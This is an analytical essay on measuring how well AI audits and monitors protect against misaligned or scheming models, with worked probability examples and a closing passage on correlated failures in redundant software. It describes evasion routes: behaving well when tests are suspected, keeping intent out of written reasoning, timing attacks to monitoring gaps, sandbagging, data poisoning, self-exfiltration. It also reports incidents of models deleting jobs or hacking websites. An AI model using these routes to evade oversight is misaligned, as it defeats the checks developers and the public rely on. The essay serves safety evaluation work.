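# Why AI safeguards must be judged by how they perform if the model is misaligned

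## What does it mean for a safeguard to work against a misaligned model?

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent serious harm from an AI model that tries to cause it without being asked. Companies that develop large models mainly use two kinds, alignment audits and monitors. In an alignment audit, investigators look for harmful aims or dispositions in a model before it goes into use. A monitor is a person or another program that reviews the model's actions or reasoning once it is in use and flags whatever looks suspicious. Developers publish figures on how often audits and monitors succeed.

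A monitor can correctly classify 99% of what it reads and still miss every harmful act, because nearly everything it reads is harmless.

### Ten harmful transcripts in ten thousand

Suppose a model produces 10,000 transcripts (records of what it wrote and did) in a week, and 10 of them contain a harmful act. Two monitors read every transcript.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts flagged, out of 10 | 0 | 9 |
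| Harmless transcripts flagged by mistake, out of 9,990 | 90 | 99 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

Monitors A and B have the same accuracy, even though A is worthless and B is rather good. A third monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, more than either of them.

Ten in 10,000 may even be too high. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught its model Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions.

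People often confuse two other percentages for Monitor B. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful transcripts, so the probability of a flag given harm is 90%. But it flags 108 transcripts in all, and only 9 of those are harmful, so the probability of harm given a flag is about 8%. Both figures are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. We calculate a conditional probability using only the cases where the condition is true, which are the 10 harmful transcripts for the first figure and the 108 flagged transcripts for the second.

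The first of these is the catch rate, also known as recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The second is precision, and it depends heavily on how common harmful cases are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, gives the formula, in which π stands for the share of all cases that are harmful:

precision = (π × catch rate) ÷ (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

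*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that was highly precise in testing, where 97% to 99% of the runs it flagged had failed. But 144 of the 165 test runs were failures, a higher proportion than any real deployment would have. With a catch rate of 63% and a false alarm rate of 10%, only 25% of the detector's flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% would be correct if 1% failed.

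The catch rate does not change when harmful cases become rarer, so it is a much better guide than accuracy. It is still incomplete for catastrophic risk because it covers all harmful transcripts, including any from a well-meaning model that made a mistake. For catastrophic risk, we need to know how the safeguard performs if the model itself is misaligned.

### The models and the tests

A misaligned model has goals or dispositions that would lead it to attempt serious harm its developer does not want. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) use the word more broadly in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, for any difference between a system's objectives and the ones its developers intended. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A model disposed to do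 the same in real work, where the changes could cause serious damage, would be misaligned in the narrower sense.

A schemer is a misaligned model that knowingly hides its aims and tries to get past safeguards. For example, a schemer might write clean code when it expects a review and plant a back door when it doesn't. Balesni and colleagues count a model as a schemer only if it has misaligned goals, conceals them, and pursues them through planning rather than by reflex.

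A model can act badly without meeting that description. When Claude models carried out real cyberattacks during security exercises in 2026, Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Catching a model that doesn't hide its actions is easier than catching a schemer.

Researchers have no ready supply of scheming models to test safeguards on, so they build substitutes. A model organism is a model that they deliberately train to be misaligned, much as biologists breed laboratory animals with a particular disease. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes organisms with a planted bias in their clinical reasoning. In a small-scale audit, another language model investigates each organism and reports whether it has a bias and what the bias is. Because the researchers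 know which bias, if any, they planted, a separate model can score the report against the true answer.

Red-teaming tests a safeguard by having people or models try to defeat it. For Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for ways past the company's internal monitoring.

### Four figures

One figure people quote when they say a safeguard works is its accuracy over all cases. The table above shows that high accuracy is not enough to establish this, because almost any monitor of rare events has it.

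Benchmarks and red-team exercises usually measure a monitor's catch rate on test cases. That rate depends on the test cases as well as the monitor, so the same monitor can have different catch rates. One monitor in the April report flagged 96% of conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a secret side task along with its assigned one, even though Anthropic had selected those conversations for stealth. The same monitor flagged 72% of artificial samples of misaligned reasoning. Part of that gap may come from counting whole conversations in one case and single responses in the other, since a conversation gives the monitor several chances to flag something.

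How well an audit performs also depends on the model it is tested on. In *How to train your model organism*, auditors who could only question a model from outside did better on organisms that stated their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, requires organisms to resist direct questioning, because one that readily reveals its behaviour is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for concealed misalignment.

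The next measure is the catch rate on real attempts, which is the share of a misaligned model's attempts at harm in deployment that the safeguard flags. This rate may be lower or higher than the rate in testing, because test cases may differ from real attempts. It is also hard to measure, because a developer can count the attempts it caught but usually has no record of the ones it missed. For example, Anthropic could report that its monitoring surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions by Claude Mythos Preview, and some dishonesty that no one had otherwise noticed, but not what share of all such actions these were.

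The fourth figure is the one that bears directly on catastrophe. Conditional effectiveness, written e, is the share of expected harm that a safeguard prevents, given that the model is misaligned. Expected harm is an average over possible outcomes: multiply the size of each harm by its probability, then add up the results. So

e = 1 − (expected harm with the safeguard ÷ expected harm without it)

where both quantities assume a misaligned model. If e is 1, the safeguard removes all the expected harm. If e is 0, it makes no difference.

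The value of e can differ greatly from the catch rate because e weighs each attempt by the damage it would do. Suppose a misaligned model makes ten attempts. Nine would each do $1 million of damage, and the tenth would do $91 million. A monitor that stops only the nine small attempts has a catch rate of 90% and an e of 0.09, while one that stops only the large attempt has a catch rate of 10% and an e of 0.91.

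The value of e can even be negative. If a developer gives a misaligned model more access because of a clean audit, the audit has increased the expected harm. This is plausible, since Anthropic wrote that staff came to use Mythos Preview more broadly, often with greater access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, because it seemed so reliable and well aligned. The company rated it the best aligned of its released models and, for reasons like this, probably the riskiest.

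Published risk assessments include quantities similar to e. Balesni and colleagues break the risk from scheming into the probability that a system can scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. The last probability is rightly conditional on the system scheming, but it can be low either because safeguards would stop a schemer or because the schemer lacks the skill to do much damage, and only the first reason counts towards e.

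Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 comes closer. It factors each risk into the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated, as quoted by the commentator thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That last fraction is, in effect, 1 − e. thezvi objects that this factoring is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the parts. The objection is fair and also applies to e, because defining e specifies what to estimate without providing an estimate.

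The August report also shows that the same safeguards can have different values of e for different kinds of misalignment. In coherent misalignment, harmful aims are active in most of what the model does, even where its behaviour looks normal. Context-dependent misalignment produces harmful behaviour only in some situations. Anthropic judged that its measures were likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knew about and from unknown context-dependent misalignment. For unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, it judged them only "somewhat likely" to do so. thezvi doubts even that, arguing that pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed must already have got past the checks.

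### Catching and preventing

A monitor may notice a harmful act only after the harm is done. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI coding assistant whose actions looked benign until it wiped a startup's production database in July 2025, during what should have been a routine migration. The paper then compares two hypothetical detectors, each 90% accurate, on a 20-step task. One raises the alarm at step 4 and prevents 80% of the harmful actions that would have followed. The other raises it at the last step, when it can only help with a later investigation.

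Their measurements suggest that the problem is practical. A guardrail built from 847 fixed patterns flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent went wrong. But the alert came within three steps after the first bad action in only 23% of those flagged runs, about what random timing would produce. The guardrail therefore flagged roughly 20% of all bad runs (86% × 23%) at a useful moment.

Most of the other alerts flagged harmless code before anything had gone wrong, and Felicia and colleagues give no credit for those. This is sensible if the aim is to measure recognition. But an operator who halted the agent at every alert would still have prevented the harm, while also stopping a good deal of legitimate work. Language models wrote the test runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, so the results are evidence about when detectors raise alerts and much weaker evidence about how a misaligned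 model would behave.

A flag also has to reach someone who can act on it. The main monitoring in the April report reviews activity after it has happened. Its broader monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reviews, a second stage discards 95% of those flags, and about 30 transcript summaries a week reach a researcher. Twice, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. Monitors flagged both incidents, but the later stage passed neither on, probably because it concentrates on other, higher-risk behaviour. A benchmark would count both as catches. Anthropic claims a significant layer of defence only against threats "that we can recover from". If a model copied itself to servers outside the company, a flag the next morning would be of limited help.

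A monitor can also prevent more harm than it catches. A misaligned model might decide that the risk of discovery is too great and attempt nothing, in which case the monitor would have prevented all the harm without catching anything. Anthropic raises this possibility as a warning, because a model that holds back for fear of discovery looks the same in deployment as one with nothing to hide. It adds a worse variant, in which the model acts only in ways that stay unnoticed for months. It thinks either strategy is very unlikely in models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. Deterrence depends on what the model believes the monitor can do, which the model may overestimate or underestimate. A single catch can also prevent every later attempt if the developer responds by withdrawing the model.

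### Which number to use

The thesis is that developers, and anyone who relies on their assurances, should judge a safeguard against catastrophic misalignment by the share of expected harm it would prevent if the model were misaligned. Whether the safeguard is worth its cost also depends on that share.

This claim is about which number to use and does not imply that any present model is misaligned. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that it did not believe Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, and called the overall risk very low. In August it raised its rating to "low" and, according to SiliconANGLE, attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. In September Anthropic reported that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test or task). How reassuring such a result is depends on what share of real attempts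 the monitor would catch. If it would flag 90% of them, finding none is good evidence that there were few or none. If it would flag 5%, a model could make a dozen attempts and still have a better than even chance that the monitor missed them all.

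## Is a misaligned model harder to catch than an average test case?

A monitor might flag 90% of a misaligned model's attempts or only 5%, depending on how those attempts differ from the monitor's test cases. Real attempts might be harder to catch, because a model trying to avoid detection can adapt to the monitor. But they might be easier to catch, because serious harm usually takes many steps and the model could make a mistake at any of them.

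### A failure that responds to the safeguard

If an inspection finds 9 out of 10 known faults in one batch of valves, it will probably find about the same share in the next batch, because a faulty valve leaks whether or not an inspector is watching. A scheming model may behave differently when it thinks someone is checking, so we can't assume in the same way that a catch rate measured in tests will hold in deployment.

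A scheming model can behave well whenever it suspects a test. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* describes one that does harm only when it is sure nobody could have made the situation up. Building tests that realistic could take a lot of work, and the testers would never know whether they had removed every giveaway. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing without writing the suspicion down. Training can make the problem worse. A model trained on artificial temptations may learn to behave well in general, or only when a temptation looks artificial, and it would pass further tests of the same kind in either case.

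A schemer can also pass tests that it doesn't recognise, by rarely doing harm. Redwood Research assumes that a developer could afford to test a model on perhaps 0.1% as many inputs as it will meet in deployment. Suppose a model will carry out a million tasks in deployment and 1,000 in testing, and does something harmful in one task out of 100,000. The chance that testing includes a harmful act is about 1%, yet deployment will include ten on average. This is a much bigger problem for audits than for monitors, because a monitor has a chance to catch each of the ten. The strategy fails if the model will get only a handful of opportunities to do harm, because it would then have to take a much larger share of them.

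For these reasons, Redwood Research doubts that a developer can learn very much from a clean result. Its example starts with a 20% chance that the model is a schemer. If the tests pass 5% of schemers and 90% of other models, a non-schemer is 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer, and the chance that a model which passes is a schemer falls to about 1.4%. Redwood thinks that real red-teaming might achieve a ratio of 2 and would struggle to reach 10. A ratio of 2 would lower the chance only to 11%.

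Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so a schemer would also try to keep its intent out of that text. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning gives a complete picture of how the model reached its answer. It claims only that Mythos Preview probably can't think something through in many steps without writing it down. The model would have to do any unwritten reasoning within a single pass through its network, which produces one small piece of text. This limits complicated plans much more than simple ones. A model might not need a plan to do deliberately poor work on safety research, for example.

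Some of the skills that make a model dangerous would also help it hide. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's ability in software engineering and cybersecurity also makes it better at working around restrictions. If this holds generally, the misaligned models that could do the most damage, which count for most in e, are also the most likely to get past safeguards.

### Misalignment that survives training

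Oversight during training may filter out the misalignment that is easiest to see. Suppose that, without oversight, 100 training runs would produce 90 models that misbehave openly and 10 that hide their misbehavior. Oversight corrects 95% of the open cases and 20% of the hidden ones. On average, 4.5 open cases and 8 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share rises from 10% to 64%. Oversight can therefore make misalignment much rarer (by seven-eighths in this made-up example) while leaving cases that are, on average, harder to catch.

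Anthropic expects this filter to affect two kinds of misalignment differently. Misaligned models fall on a spectrum according to the fraction of possible inputs that would trigger misaligned processing somewhere inside the model. The spectrum runs from models where that processing is active nearly all the time to models where it happens occasionally on a single prompt. Coherent misalignment, near the first end, is likely to appear during training, so if it survives, the model has probably been careful or covert. Context-dependent misalignment may never have appeared in training, in which case the model hasn't learned to hide it, and it may be obvious to anyone who finds a situation that triggers it.

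Developers can strengthen this filter by accident. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because training on the reasoning could teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts while still acting on them. But in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the final model, but thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets.

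The two kinds of misalignment are also less distinct than they look. thezvi points out that the context that triggers misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a lot. Such a model would behave well in almost every audit but be dangerous in the situations that matter most, so thezvi suspects that context-dependent misalignment may be no less dangerous than the other kind, and possibly more. I would qualify this in Anthropic's favour only if the trigger were unrelated to opportunity, because most misbehaviour would then happen where it could do little damage.

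### More chances to slip

The strongest argument that a misaligned model would be easier to catch comes from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. Coherent misalignment affects a model's behavior in many situations, so there are many chances to detect it. An audit may catch the model revealing its aims in its reasoning or misbehaving in a honeypot (a staged opportunity to do so). Staff may also notice something odd when they try the model on real work. A model with very narrow misalignment could easily pass the same audit, because it really is well behaved in nearly everything the auditors try.

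Suppose an audit covers 1,000 varied scenarios. A coherently misaligned model has harmful aims active in 800 of them and reveals those aims in 1% of the 800. If these slips are independent, the audit has a more than 99.9% chance of detecting at least one. To have an even chance of passing undetected, the model would have to slip in fewer than one in 1,000 of the scenarios where its harmful aims are active. The audit would have only a 1% chance of detecting a model that is misaligned in one scenario out of 100,000, even if that model made no effort to hide it.

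Current models may not be reliable enough to hide that well. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that the model sometimes got dates wrong, ignored available tools or deleted files by accident. Anthropic took this as indirect evidence that the model couldn't conceal a goal across a very large number of tests and monitored conversations. The evidence is rather weak, because hiding a goal may be easier than difficult engineering work. In most scenarios, a scheming model could do its job honestly and would have nothing to give away.

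A stronger argument is that some kinds of serious harm need many harmful acts, so the chance of detection rises with the amount of harm. A model that tried to set back safety research by doing slightly poor work would have to do so very often, while keeping its results close to what researchers expect from its performance elsewhere. Anthropic accepts that it could miss rare, minor underperformance, but that would also do little damage. Underperformance frequent and severe enough to matter would probably be noticeable to researchers, who pay close attention to the quality of the model's work.

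Many plans would also need separate copies of the model to cooperate. Copies in different sessions mostly have to communicate through code, messages and other text that monitors or employees can read. Anthropic expects that if a plan spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably come across it. Staff also check the model's work for ordinary mistakes, and those checks can catch deliberate ones. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

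Finally, a schemer can hide only if it can reason without writing its thoughts down, keep secrets under questioning and judge when it is safe to act. Anthropic has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview can't do these things reliably, partly because no recent Claude model could keep a password secret throughout long conversations. Redwood Research thinks the weakest schemers might be careless and easy to trick, which would be very good news if they appeared before the stronger ones.

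Anthropic's reasoning relies heavily on this last argument, which could stop being true. In August, the company still judged that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, calls this the most important claim, because much of the rest treats a lack of warning signs as evidence of safety. By then Anthropic had a more capable internal model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

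thezvi questions whether Anthropic would notice such signs, and points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs. In three incidents they hacked real websites without trying to hide it, yet Anthropic discovered this only in a large review that it carried out after similar trouble at OpenAI.

### When the monitor discourages the attempt

Whether a monitor deters a model depends on what the model expects to gain and lose. Let q be the model's own estimate of the chance that an attempt would end in discovery, G what it would gain from success and K what it would lose if discovered. A model that weighs these up will make the attempt only if

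(1 − q) × G > q × K

which is the same as q < G ÷ (G + K). If discovery would cost the model four times what success would gain it, any q above 20% is enough to deter it. A fairly poor monitor might therefore prevent nearly all attempts. Tests that instruct a model to attempt something harmful leave this effect out altogether, so they can underestimate e.

However, q is the model's belief about one particular attempt. A model that knows of a gap in the monitoring will set q close to zero when it can use that gap, however good the monitor is elsewhere. An overconfident model may set q that low without knowing of any gap. K may also be small if the model expects the developer to replace it soon anyway. And context-dependent misalignment may not involve weighing consequences at all. Even a model that is deterred today might only be waiting until it has more access or less supervision. In that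 case the monitor has only delayed the harm, and the later attempt could be worse.

Anthropic says its monitoring depends to a significant extent on models lacking knowledge of how it works, and most of its agents receive no information about it. This secrecy makes gaps in the monitoring harder to exploit, but a monitor is also less likely to deter a model that is unaware of it. For deterrence, the developer would want to tell the model that the monitoring is good without revealing where it is weak.

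### Twenty attempts

A monitor with a low catch rate can still be useful against a model that keeps trying. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses 20 in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it has about an 88% chance of catching at least one.

The result is very different if the monitor would miss all 20 attempts for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it can recognise this kind of attempt. If it misses the first one, it will miss the other 19 too, so the chance of at least one catch stays at 10%.

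The table adds a case in between. It also shows how much harm the monitor prevents if every attempt does the same damage, the monitor reviews each attempt after it happens, and the developer withdraws the model after the first catch.

| How the 20 attempts are related | Chance of at least one catch | Harm prevented if none can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 10% catch rate | 88% | 56% |
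| 50% chance of a shared blind spot, otherwise independent with a 20% catch rate | 49% | 38% |
| 90% chance of a shared blind spot, otherwise the monitor catches every attempt | 10% | just under 10% |

The average catch rate is 10% in every row. In the first row, the model makes an average of 8.8 attempts before the developer withdraws it or it reaches 20 attempts, and the damage from those attempts remains. If the developer could undo all of that damage after catching the model, the share of harm prevented would rise from 56% to 88%.

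What the model knows largely determines which row is closest to reality. Anthropic knows of gaps in its monitoring that a model could in principle predict, and a human tester found an approach that the monitor almost never flagged. But when Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, the model didn't mention the ones Anthropic knew about. The company therefore treats the gaps as a fixed reduction in the catch rate, which is close to the first row. It accepts that this would be less accurate if someone had planted instructions for evading the monitoring in the model's training data.

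Even without inside knowledge, copies of one model may make similar attempts because they think alike, and a monitor that mistakes one attempt for an honest error may make the same mistake with the rest. thezvi raises the related concern that dangerous misbehaviour might not look different from the misbehaviour developers already see and tolerate. But when attempts are similar, a developer that recognises one knows what to search for and may be able to find and reverse the others.

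*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the repeated-attempt argument, which Anthropic set out in August. Its four steps are that a model that attempts harm will probably do so several times, that many of the attempts will happen where a monitor can see them, that the monitor will detect at least one, and that Anthropic will then mitigate the harm. All four steps have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there would be a 41% chance that all four held. Even at 95% each, the chance would be only 81%. The argument covers only reversible harm from internal use, and it leaves out widespread sandbagging and unknown misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour.

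### Never, once or at least twice

The first of those steps needs its own support, because a patient model might make a single attempt. Anthropic offered a calculation for this in April. Suppose a model gets n good opportunities and independently decides to attack at each one with probability p. The probability of exactly one attack is

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

This is highest when p = 1/n, which gives one attack on average. The probability of exactly one attack is then (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls towards 1/2.718, or about 37%, as n grows. So even a model that chose the best possible rate for attacking exactly once would have a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. (The formula printed in Anthropic's footnote for this second probability leaves out a "1 minus", but the 63% is correct.)

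Anthropic uses this to support its view that a model which attacked once would probably attack several times, but the calculation doesn't show that. The 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack, which we have to exclude if we know the model attacks at least once. The remaining possibilities are exactly one attack (37%) and two or more (26%). The chance of two or more is then 26 ÷ 63, or about 42%, so a single attack is more likely.

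This second figure is the relevant one for e, because a model that never attacks does no harm with or without a monitor. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates, assuming many opportunities. Its last column assumes that the monitor independently catches 10% of attacks.

| Average number of attacks | Chance of no attack | Chance of two or more, given at least one | Chance of a catch, given at least one |
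|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 23% | 12% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 27% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | over 99% | 63% |

Repetition hardly helps the monitor until the model attacks several times on average.

Anthropic also doubts that Mythos Preview could tune its attack rate so precisely. Any other value of p makes the model less likely to attack exactly once, which raises the 63%. If the model attacks too often, the monitor gets more chances to catch it, but if it attacks too rarely, it will usually do nothing, and any attack it does make will probably be the only one. In tests without an obvious source of randomness, models that Anthropic asked to act at a low rate tended not to act at all. This suggests that attacks would be rare, but it doesn't make an attack easier to catch.

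### What decides the direction

The number of acts a plan requires is better evidence of whether a model would act repeatedly than any assumption about how often it would choose to attack. In April, Anthropic considered six ways a misaligned model inside the company could contribute to later serious harm, and rated how much monitoring reduced the risk from each.

| Route | What the model would have to do | Rating of monitoring |
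|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Do poor work very often, in ways that look like ordinary mistakes | Weak |
| Targeted interference with safety research | Tamper with a few well-chosen experiments or systems | Moderate |
| Back doors in code for later models | Plan carefully, make many attempts, or both | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Add enough data to change a model without leaving obvious evidence | Weak |
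| Copying a model to outside servers | Take several very suspicious steps, then keep the copy running | Weak |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Launch it once, then keep it hidden | Weak |

The two routes rated moderate are those where Anthropic thinks catching a fairly low percentage of attempts would be enough. For targeted interference, a low percentage would be enough because staff could reverse most of the damage if they found it quickly, and one discovery would lead them to look for others. Widespread sandbagging needs far more acts, but that helps only if the monitor has some chance of recognising each one, and each looks so much like a mistake that the monitor may have nothing definite to flag.

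The model's capability and its knowledge of the monitoring affect that chance. A model that can't keep a secret will be easier to catch than a stealthy test case, especially if it doesn't know how the monitoring works. A more capable model that has learned where the gaps are could make 20 attempts with little more risk of being caught than if it made one. The same monitor could therefore have a high e for one generation of models and a low e for the next.

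Anthropic calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for harm that can't be undone, so protection against such harm depends on blocking the action before it happens. For its most autonomous internal uses, the company runs models inside restricted environments or uses classifiers that can stop an action. As of April, it had not evaluated either measure against the six routes, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the measures.

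## How can an average catch rate overstate protection?

An average catch rate counts every misaligned model equally. If the safeguard misses the most dangerous models, the catch rate could be far higher than the share of harm prevented, even if a developer measured the rate perfectly, on test cases in the right proportions.

### Careless and capable models

Suppose, using invented figures, that if a developer's next model is misaligned, there is an 80% chance that it is careless and a 20% chance that it is capable. The developer runs one audit and withdraws any model that the audit catches, which prevents the harm. Every serious harm is the same size.

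| | Careless | Capable | All misaligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of misaligned models | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Probability of serious harm without the audit | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.116 |
| Contribution to expected harm | 0.016 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| Expected harm the audit prevents | 0.0152 | 0.02 | 0.0352 |

The average catch rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%, or 80%. But the audit prevents only 0.0352 of the 0.116 expected harm, so its conditional effectiveness, e, is about 30%. This is lower than the catch rate because capable models are a fifth of all misaligned models but account for 86% of the expected harm, and the audit misses four out of five of them.

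A developer might reply that capable models are much rarer than this. The next table changes their share and leaves everything else the same.

| Capable models as a share of misaligned models | Average catch rate | Harm prevented (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 80% |
| 5% | 91% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 58% | 23% |

If the share rises from 1% to 5%, the average catch rate falls by only three percentage points, but e falls by 28. The developer would therefore need to know quite precisely how likely a capable model is, and it can't learn that from a set of test cases because it chose the mix of cases itself.

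### The covariance formula

Let h be the probability that a misaligned model of a given type would cause serious harm without the safeguard. Because a catch prevents the harm, each type's e is the same as its catch rate. Then

mean of (h × e) = (mean of h × mean of e) + covariance of h and e

where each mean is an average over the types, weighted by how common they are. In the example, this is 0.0928 − 0.0576 = 0.0352.

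The covariance measures whether h and e tend to be high together. A negative covariance means that the models most likely to do serious harm are the ones the safeguard is least likely to catch. That would be true if, as the previous section discussed, the skills that make a model dangerous also help it hide. Dividing the formula by the mean of h gives the safeguard's overall effectiveness:

overall e = average catch rate + (covariance ÷ mean of h)

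Here that is 80% minus about 50 percentage points, or about 30%. If all types are equally easy to catch, or if all are equally dangerous, the correction is zero and the average catch rate is the right number to use.

The covariance can also be positive. Suppose the careless models have a 0.5 probability of causing serious harm and the capable models have a probability of 0.02, perhaps because serious harm requires so many visible steps that only a reckless model would try it. The average catch rate is still 80%, but the covariance is now +0.0576, and the audit prevents 0.3808 of an expected harm of 0.404, or 94%. In this case, the average catch rate would understate the audit's protection.

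### Multiplying separate estimates

Risk analysts have argued over a similar problem in counterterrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods that calculate the risk of a terrorist attack as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, write this as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times the consequence of a successful attack. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, had already objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among its components.

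A developer would make the same mistake by multiplying the average probability of harm, 0.116, by the audit's average miss rate, 20%. The product is 0.0232, but the expected harm that remains is 0.0808, about three and a half times as much.

The error can also lead a developer to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose staff could instead check a random sample of the model's work, and that this would catch 60% of either type because the checks don't depend on how suspicious the work looks. Multiplying averages gives a remaining harm of 0.0464 for random checks, twice the figure for the audit. But random checks work equally well on both types, so their true figure is also 0.0464, much lower than the audit's true figure of 0.0808. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how omitting correlations can reverse a ranking in this way.

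They were answering Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula and complained that their toy examples didn't show their methods would work at full scale. They replied, correctly, that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. But such an example doesn't show how large the error is in practice, which depends on correlations that are hard to measure. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was less critical, judging it suitable to treat risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

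The two positions can be reconciled, because multiplying works if each factor takes the earlier ones into account. In the example, 0.116 × 0.70 gives the right answer if 0.70 is the share of harm, not of models, that gets past the audit.

Brown and Cox also describe a correlation that the attacker creates by choosing when to act. Suppose a monitor would catch 95% of attempts on four days out of five and 20% on the fifth, perhaps because experienced reviewers are away. A model that picks a day at random faces an average catch rate of 80%, but one that knows the schedule can wait for the fifth day and face a rate of 20%. The phrase "given that it occurs" is therefore ambiguous until we know how the attacker chooses when to act.

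In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from each to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the defender might put everything into defending against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, it has a 40% chance of switching to A. Defending against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives. Dividing the defences saves 576,000, an advantage that is small with these numbers but comes entirely from planning for what the attacker might learn.

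### Adding a second layer

Developers rarely rely on a single check. Suppose ours adds a monitor with the same catch rates as the audit, 95% for careless models and 20% for capable ones, and that the two safeguards' results are independent within each type. Together they would miss 13% of misaligned models. Multiplying their average miss rates of 20% would give only 4%, because it ignores that most models that get past the audit are capable ones, which the monitor also usually misses.

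13% of the models would actually get past both safeguards. A careless model does so with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and a capable one with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Since 80% of the models are careless and 20% are capable, the average is 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 64%, and almost all of it comes from the capable models.

The monitor does worse than expected because the audit has already removed most of the models that are easy to catch. Out of every 100 misaligned models, 4 careless and 16 capable ones pass the audit. The monitor catches 95% of careless models but only 20% of capable ones, so it catches 35% of the models that pass (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20%). A developer who tested the monitor on the original mix would have measured a catch rate of 80%.

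A clean audit still makes it less likely that a model is misaligned, but the misaligned models that pass have an average probability of causing serious harm of 0.404, compared with 0.116 for all misaligned models before the audit. The audit therefore cuts the number of misaligned models by 80% but the expected harm by only 30%.

The table adds a third layer of the same kind.

| Number of layers | Missed, according to the product of averages | Actually missed | Capable share of those missed | Harm prevented |
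|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | over 99% | 56% |

The extra layers do help, but the developer would need 14 layers in total to prevent 96% of the harm, whereas multiplying the average catch rates would suggest that two are enough.

### Why independent programs fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing them several times. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and the system uses the answer most of them give. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the proposal to 1978 and reports new experiments with it, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. If two programs each failed once in 1,000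 runs and their failures were independent, they would fail together only once in a million runs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this reasoning fails even if the teams never communicate. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input, they defined θ as the share of those programs that would fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

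probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

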